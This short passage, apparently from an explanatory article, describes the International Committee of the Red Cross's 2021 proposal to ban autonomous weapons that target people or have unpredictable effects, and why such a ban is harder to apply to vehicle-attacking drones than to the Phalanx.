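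In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. The ban would still allow the Phalanx to fire at missiles. It would be harder to apply to a drone that attacks vehicles, because vehicles usually have people in them and a soldier who sees the drone coming cannot tell whether its software targets people or vehicles.
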